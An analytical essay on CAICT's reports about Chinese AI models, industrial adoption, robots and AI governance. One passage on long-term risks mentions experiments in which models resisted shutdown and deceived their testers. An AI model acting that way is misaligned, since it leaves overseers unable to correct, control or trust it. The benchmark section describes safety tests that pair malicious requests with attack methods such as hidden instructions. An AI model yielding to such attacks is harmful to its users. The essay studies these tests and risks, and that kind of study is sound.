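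CAICT finds that Chinese models match foreign ones on basic abilities but clearly trail in reasoning. The match could partly result from tests that are too easy. CAICT says that older tests such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) no longer reach the limits of what models can do. When every leading model scores near the top, the scores can hide real differences in ability. The gap in reasoning is more believable because harder questions leave room for differences to appear. CAICT also acknowledges other faults in AI testing, including developers who game the rankings and exam-style questions that resemble no real job.

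According to CAICT, the share of fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular purpose) built on Chinese open models rose from 10% in February 2024 to 60% in August 2025, but Chinese open models' share of monthly downloads worldwide peaked at 17.1%. The two figures measure different kinds of use, and the fine-tuning share is probably the better guide to what developers choose to build on. A high share may reflect price and permissive licences as much as the models' ability.

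### Large models in factories

In December 2024, CAICT observed that large models were spreading fastest in research and design, at the front of the industrial chain, and in operations and management, at the back. A year later, it reported that production, in the middle of the chain, had risen from 18.8% to 25.9% of industrial uses. Management's share had grown slightly and was still the largest, while design's had fallen slightly.

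Those changes do not quite add up. Production gained 7.1 percentage points and management also gained, so the other categories must have lost more than 7.1 points in total. Either design fell by more than "slight" suggests, or another category shrank and CAICT did not mention it.

The shares appear to come from a collection of cases, and a share of cases is a poor measure of adoption. CAICT gives the percentages without the totals, so a rise in production's share doesn't establish that the number of production cases rose. If CAICT had 1,000 cases in the first year, 188 would be in production. If the collection then grew to 2,000, production would have 518 cases, but if it shrank to 700, production would have only 181. A case also counts once whether it is a trial on one machine or a system running in 50 factories, and companies are more likely to publicise their successes than their failures.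 The figures can show where firms and their suppliers say they are trying large models, but not how much of China's factory output depends on them.

Some individual examples are more informative. CAICT reports that a prediction model at one steel plant needed only a few months of data to improve forecasts of how far hot steel spreads as it passes through the rollers. The share of forecasts within 2 millimetres rose to 83%, which still leaves about one in six outside that limit.

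### Agents and robots

CAICT expected agents to become a standard feature of large models, and it expected small teams to do the work of large ones. It even predicted many "unicorns", start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, with only a few people each, though it gave no date. Agents were already becoming standard. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy could run four agents at once on a hard task, and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 combined reasoning, coding and agent abilities in one model. CAICT gave no example of such a small unicorn. The "AI-native" firms it listed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, employ far more than a few people.

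CAICT was more cautious about robots. In January 2026 it described humanoids as machines mostly for teaching, shows and reception desks. It listed three obstacles to serious work: too little data, poor performance on unfamiliar tasks, and difficulty coordinating a model with a moving body. The industry commonly estimated that robots would need at least a million hours of recorded real-world behaviour, and perhaps ten million, far more than anyone had. China had 30 completed training grounds where robots could collect some of this data. CAICT also placed hope in world models, which predict how a scene will change so that a robot can test an action before taking it, but described them as only beginning to emerge.

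Some humanoid robots were already training in real factories. CAICT reports that robots from the Chinese company UBTech became about 25% more efficient at moving goods at a plant of the carmaker Zeekr, over several rounds of training and a change of model. CAICT does not compare them with human workers, so the gain could have started from a very low base. It is also far from CAICT's stated goal for robots, which is to pass a "physical Turing test", with the senses and movement of a living creature.

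## Projections and proposals on AI governance

CAICT's governance papers contain few forecasts. Most of their statements about the future are advice, which CAICT often followed itself by drafting a standard or starting a test. Proposals fulfilled this way are evidence of CAICT's influence, not its foresight. The few forecasts concern what governments and companies would do, and have a mixed record.

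### From trustworthy AI to large models

CAICT published a white paper on AI security in 2018, but its later governance papers draw more on the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which it wrote with JD Explore Academy. The two institutes argued that AI principles already existed, since the G20 countries had endorsed a set in June 2019, and that companies now had to turn them into products.

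CAICT recommended two techniques to engineers: federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can pick out one person's records. It recommended that policymakers consider more legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial AI insurance, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence. China later wrote more legislation, but one subject at a time. In December 2024, CAICT again included insurance, as a way for companies to share risks that threaten large financial losses but little social harm. By January 2026, it had dropped insurance from its framework.

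After ChatGPT's release, CAICT and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described three difficulties in regulating large models in *大模型治理蓝皮报告* (2023): the models may develop in ways that are hard to control, they change faster than rules do, and their opacity makes it hard to assign blame. The two institutes concluded that a single approval before launch could no longer work, and favoured "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as the technology changes and combining binding law with voluntary standards.

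The case against one-off approval is strong, because checking one version of a model provides little information about the next. But it supports repeated checks, which could equally be compulsory. Chinese policy had not moved far towards voluntary measures by 2024. *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* (刘肖肖 and 杨国梁, 2025) analysed policy texts from 2017 to 2024 and found that hard regulation dominated and softer constraints were weak. It called for more of the mix that CAICT had recommended.

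In December 2023, CAICT's *人工智能伦理治理研究报告(2023年)* forecast that graded rules, technical tools and wider participation would improve the ethical governance of AI. MIIT and other departments published draft measures on AI ethics in August 2025. CAICT belongs to MIIT, so it may have known what the ministry was planning.

### Risk management in 2024

The AI governance blue book of December 2024 is difficult to assess because its text is not readily available. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, published by the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union (ITU), lists it with a CAICT web address that does not open. The entry names MIIT as author and CAICT as publisher, which makes the book look more official than CAICT's blue books usually are. In January 2026, CAICT cited the book as groundwork for its account of the broad requirements of AI governance, but did not repeat the book's list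 of risks, comparison of countries or outlook.

In the same month, CAICT's AI institute published a separate report, *人工智能风险治理报告(2024年)* (2024), which covers risks and national approaches but is not a substitute for the blue book. The report divides the risks into inherent ones, which come from a system's data, algorithms, software or hardware, and derived ones, which come from its use. Poisoned training data is an inherent risk. Derived risks include job losses, help with making weapons, and fraud, such as a deepfake scam in Hong Kong that cost the victims 200 million Hong Kong dollars.

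Some of the examples need checking. CAICT writes that OpenAI's o1 model carried the highest level of risk on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium", the highest rating it had given any model until then.

CAICT describes a cycle in which a company looks for risks, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, and compares the result with what it is willing to accept. The company can then avoid a risk by delaying or cancelling the system, reduce it, share it through insurance, or accept it and keep watching. CAICT states that removing all risk is neither worth pursuing nor technically possible. It leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the hardest part, especially when other people bear the harm.

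CAICT wants industry to take a larger role in AI governance because law is slow, AI products cross borders and many companies contribute to one system. Industry can act faster than law, but companies write rules for themselves quickly only when they want to. CAICT also has an interest in industry taking this role, because it organises the industry alliance and its tests.

### Two horizontal lines and three vertical ones

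The safety governance report of January 2026 is the blue book's successor. Its centrepiece is a framework that CAICT calls "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontal lines are management and technology. The vertical ones are the stages of development, deployment and application. Together they make six sets of tasks:

| | Development | Deployment | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
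| Management | Set red lines and acceptable risk; assess likely effects at the start | Choose where to run the model; test before launch and update afterwards | Build risk checks into daily work; complete the required filings |
| Technology | Filter training data; train for safe answers; attack the model to find weaknesses | Secure the cloud, software and code; add guardrails | Control access; label output; monitor for failures |

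Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant for its customers. During development, managers decide what the assistant must never do, while engineers clean the training data and show the model pairs of safe and unsafe answers. A red team then tries to make it misbehave. Before launch, the bank would probably install the model on its own servers, as CAICT recommends for sensitive fields, and scan the surrounding software for security vulnerabilities.

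The bank also adds guardrails, which CAICT arranges in three levels. The first and simplest blocks forbidden words, the second tries to recognise harmful intent behind harmless wording, and the third limits what an agent may do, for instance by requiring a person to confirm a payment. Postal Savings Bank of China combines a word filter with a small fine-tuned model and checks both the customer's question and the assistant's answer. Once the service is running, the bank controls which records the assistant can read, labels its output and monitors for problems, including customers becoming emotionally dependent on the assistant.

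The framework is a sensible checklist, and it shows that a safe model can still become part of an unsafe product. Its main weakness is that different companies often handle the three stages. CAICT acknowledges that a firm using another company's model may know little about the model's data or design. Such a firm can add guardrails and reference material, but it cannot remove faults inside the model. CAICT also sees a problem within large companies, where one department usually handles AI safety but needs the cooperation of engineers, lawyers and other staff.

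CAICT tells companies to set their own thresholds for holding back a product, rather than setting a common one. As an example, it cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company deploys only models of medium risk or lower. CAICT attributes this rule, along with four risk levels and a persuasion category, to the framework's second version, but they come from the first. In the second version, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category and reduced the risk levels to two.

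### Hallucinations and the safety benchmark

The hallucination rates in the safety report, above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal ones, come from CAICT's own tests. Testers identify factual errors by comparing an answer with reliable sources or a bank of known answers. They identify errors of faithfulness by checking whether the answer contradicts the user's request or the earlier conversation.

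CAICT doesn't name the models or describe the questions behind these two results. Hallucination rates depend heavily on both, since a test of obscure facts will produce more errors than one about capital cities. The figures are good evidence that hallucination was still a serious problem in CAICT's tests, but they are not a reliable guide to error rates in ordinary work.

They also do not support CAICT's claim that hallucinations increase as models become more creative, because supporting it would require results from weaker and stronger models on the same questions. The claim fits poorly with CAICT's industry report of the same month, in which CAICT expects hallucinations to become less common.

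CAICT launched a wider test, the AI Safety Benchmark, through the industry alliance in April 2024. It started with more than 500,000 test inputs on content safety and had grown to more than a million items by January 2026. More than 30 organisations take part. The questions cover forbidden content, data security and social ethics, and testers combine them with more than 20 attack methods, such as hiding an instruction inside other text. A 2025 revision reorganised the benchmark around content, protection, applications, particular settings and frontier risks.

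To test models that write computer code, for example, CAICT turns pieces of real open-source projects into malicious requests across 9 programming languages, 14 functions and 13 methods of attack, which makes 1,638 possible combinations. If the 15,000 or so items were spread evenly, each combination would have about nine. The full set is large enough to reveal broad weaknesses, but nine items would support few reliable conclusions about a single combination.

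CAICT admits that the industry has not agreed on methods, data or measures, so results from different testers are hard to compare. The number of questions in its own benchmark matters less than whether developers have trained their models on similar ones.

### What voluntary disclosure can show

The AI Safety Commitments cover risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research on frontier safety. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, including the structure of their safety teams, their red-team testing methods and their emergency plans. The other four of the 22 signatories did not necessarily refuse to disclose theirs, since some may have signed later.

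The 18 companies gave 43 examples, an average of 2.4 each, for commitments in six areas. CAICT calls them "typical practices", so the companies may have done more than it lists. Customers and journalists can hold a company to what it discloses. The disclosures can show that a company has a safety team or a written procedure, but not how often the procedure fails or whether a manager can overrule the safety team before an important launch.

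CAICT seems to recognise this. It suggests trials in controlled environments and work with third parties, partly to verify the disclosures. Incident records and test results for named models would help more than further descriptions of good practice.

By September 2025, twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of promises from the 2024 Seoul summit. They agreed to set risk thresholds and to stop development or deployment if the danger became too great. CAICT mentions no similar stopping point in its description of the Chinese commitments. The Seoul promises are also voluntary, so a company could set its threshold too high or ignore it.

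### The near and distant future

For the short and medium term, CAICT expects attention to turn to four subjects:

- the origin of content, with watermarks that survive editing and identify the model that made it
- explainability, with reports that show users which factors influenced a decision
- company management systems that follow a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting
- safety tests for particular industries

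CAICT was already doing much of this work. It had joined an international programme on watermarking standards in May 2024, was leading an industry standard on managing AI risk, and ran the safety benchmark. The list is therefore more informative as a work plan than as a forecast. The explainability prediction is the most at risk of the four, because it depends on scientific progress that a standards body cannot arrange. CAICT writes only that the techniques "need" to move from the laboratory to widespread use.

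CAICT warns that, in the long term, AI may surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that nobody can be sure its behaviour would remain consistent with humanity's core interests. It cites foreign experiments in which models resisted shutdown and deceived their testers. CAICT gives no date or probability for these developments, and it concedes that its analysis rests on current technology and on risks that have already appeared.

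CAICT proposes flexible regulation, international cooperation and research on safe design. None of these would directly slow AI development, whereas in 2021 CAICT and JD Explore Academy had asked for caution in research on general AI. CAICT describes the October 2025 statement on superintelligence as a warning about large potential risks, but omits its call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it could be safe. This omission makes the warning easier to reconcile with a national policy of spreading AI through the economy.

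### What governments did next

CAICT compared five approaches to regulation in December 2024 and again in January 2026:

| | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Four levels of risk under the AI Act | Proposal to postpone full application to 2028 |
| United States | National security and voluntary testing | Federal deregulation; new laws in California and New York |
| United Kingdom | Rules by sector, with trial schemes | A bill in the House of Lords; more practical focus on security |
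| Singapore | Shared responsibility and testing tools | An international pilot for testing AI applications |
| China | Rules by use and degree of harm | More rules on specific subjects, and enforcement campaigns |

In the first comparison, CAICT saw growing international attention to future and possibly catastrophic risks. It correctly expected the United Nations to create a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly did in August 2025, but this was easy to predict because member states had already committed to the panel. CAICT's description of US policy was soon out of date, because President Trump began dismantling the Biden administration's approach a month later, in January 2025. By 2026, CAICT was describing a worldwide shift from broad risks to the practical problems that hold back adoption.

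Fudan University more bluntly describes the change as a shift in the United States and parts of the West from preventing loss of control to competing over technology. It says adjustments to the AI Act in Europe ease procedural burdens.

Part of the timetable went ahead despite those adjustments. The Next Web reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026) that the European Commission had gained these powers over general-purpose models on August 2. CAICT's summary of the proposed delay was accurate, but readers could easily have concluded from it that little would happen before 2028.

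CAICT's projection for Britain was less accurate. It treated the House of Lords bill as the start of a legislative process, but the bill came from an individual member, and such bills rarely become law without government support. Fudan University reports that Britain postponed AI legislation and issued an AI Opportunities Action Plan.

China began requiring visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content on September 1, 2025. Four months later, CAICT said it expected the origin of content to become a central issue. The rules already addressed that issue, so CAICT's account of their results is more useful than its forecast. It reported that many AI-made items on short-video platforms still had no label, that hidden marks were difficult to detect accurately, and that information about a file's origin was easily lost when somebody compressed or edited the file.

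The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published draft rules for human-like companion services around the start of 2026. CAICT called them the first systematic rules for AI companionship. They address a danger CAICT also describes, that a service may encourage emotional dependence and draw people away from real relationships. The rules were still open for comment when CAICT wrote about them, so its report could not assess how well they worked.

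A general AI law made less progress. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had produced a full draft by August 2023, but it had no official standing. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) presents it in English. CAICT's January 2026 survey of Chinese regulation lists rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI, but no general law. Legislators had met the 2021 request for more law with separate rules, which suits CAICT's preference for agile governance but leaves companies to work out how the rules fit together.

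### Shared principles and conflicting incentives

CAICT's papers support the view that Chinese and foreign ideas about AI safety are converging. The framework draws on the American risk management framework and an international management standard, and CAICT recommends test methods from Anthropic, OpenAI and the British group Apollo Research. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* treats CAICT's testing as comparable to the work of foreign safety institutes. This overlap should make joint work on testing easier.

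Chinese and foreign testers can still mean different things by "safety". The first category in CAICT's safety benchmark is "bottom lines and red lines", which in Chinese regulation include limits on political content. A model could raise its safety score by refusing political questions that a foreign tester would want it to answer.

Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* stresses the tension between China's efforts to control AI and its efforts to catch up in a technology with economic and military uses. By this account, officials may relax a rule when it slows Chinese companies and tighten it when a product threatens political control, regardless of the technical risk.

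CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) lists more than 50 large models that Chinese provincial and local governments had deployed. In a note on its translation of the report, CSET accepts that such systems could improve public services, but points out that many of these governments want to detect and suppress social disturbances early. It concludes that they are using the models to strengthen state surveillance. Under CAICT's 2026 framework, government departments should deploy models securely, but the harms it lists for prevention do not include surveillance by those departments.
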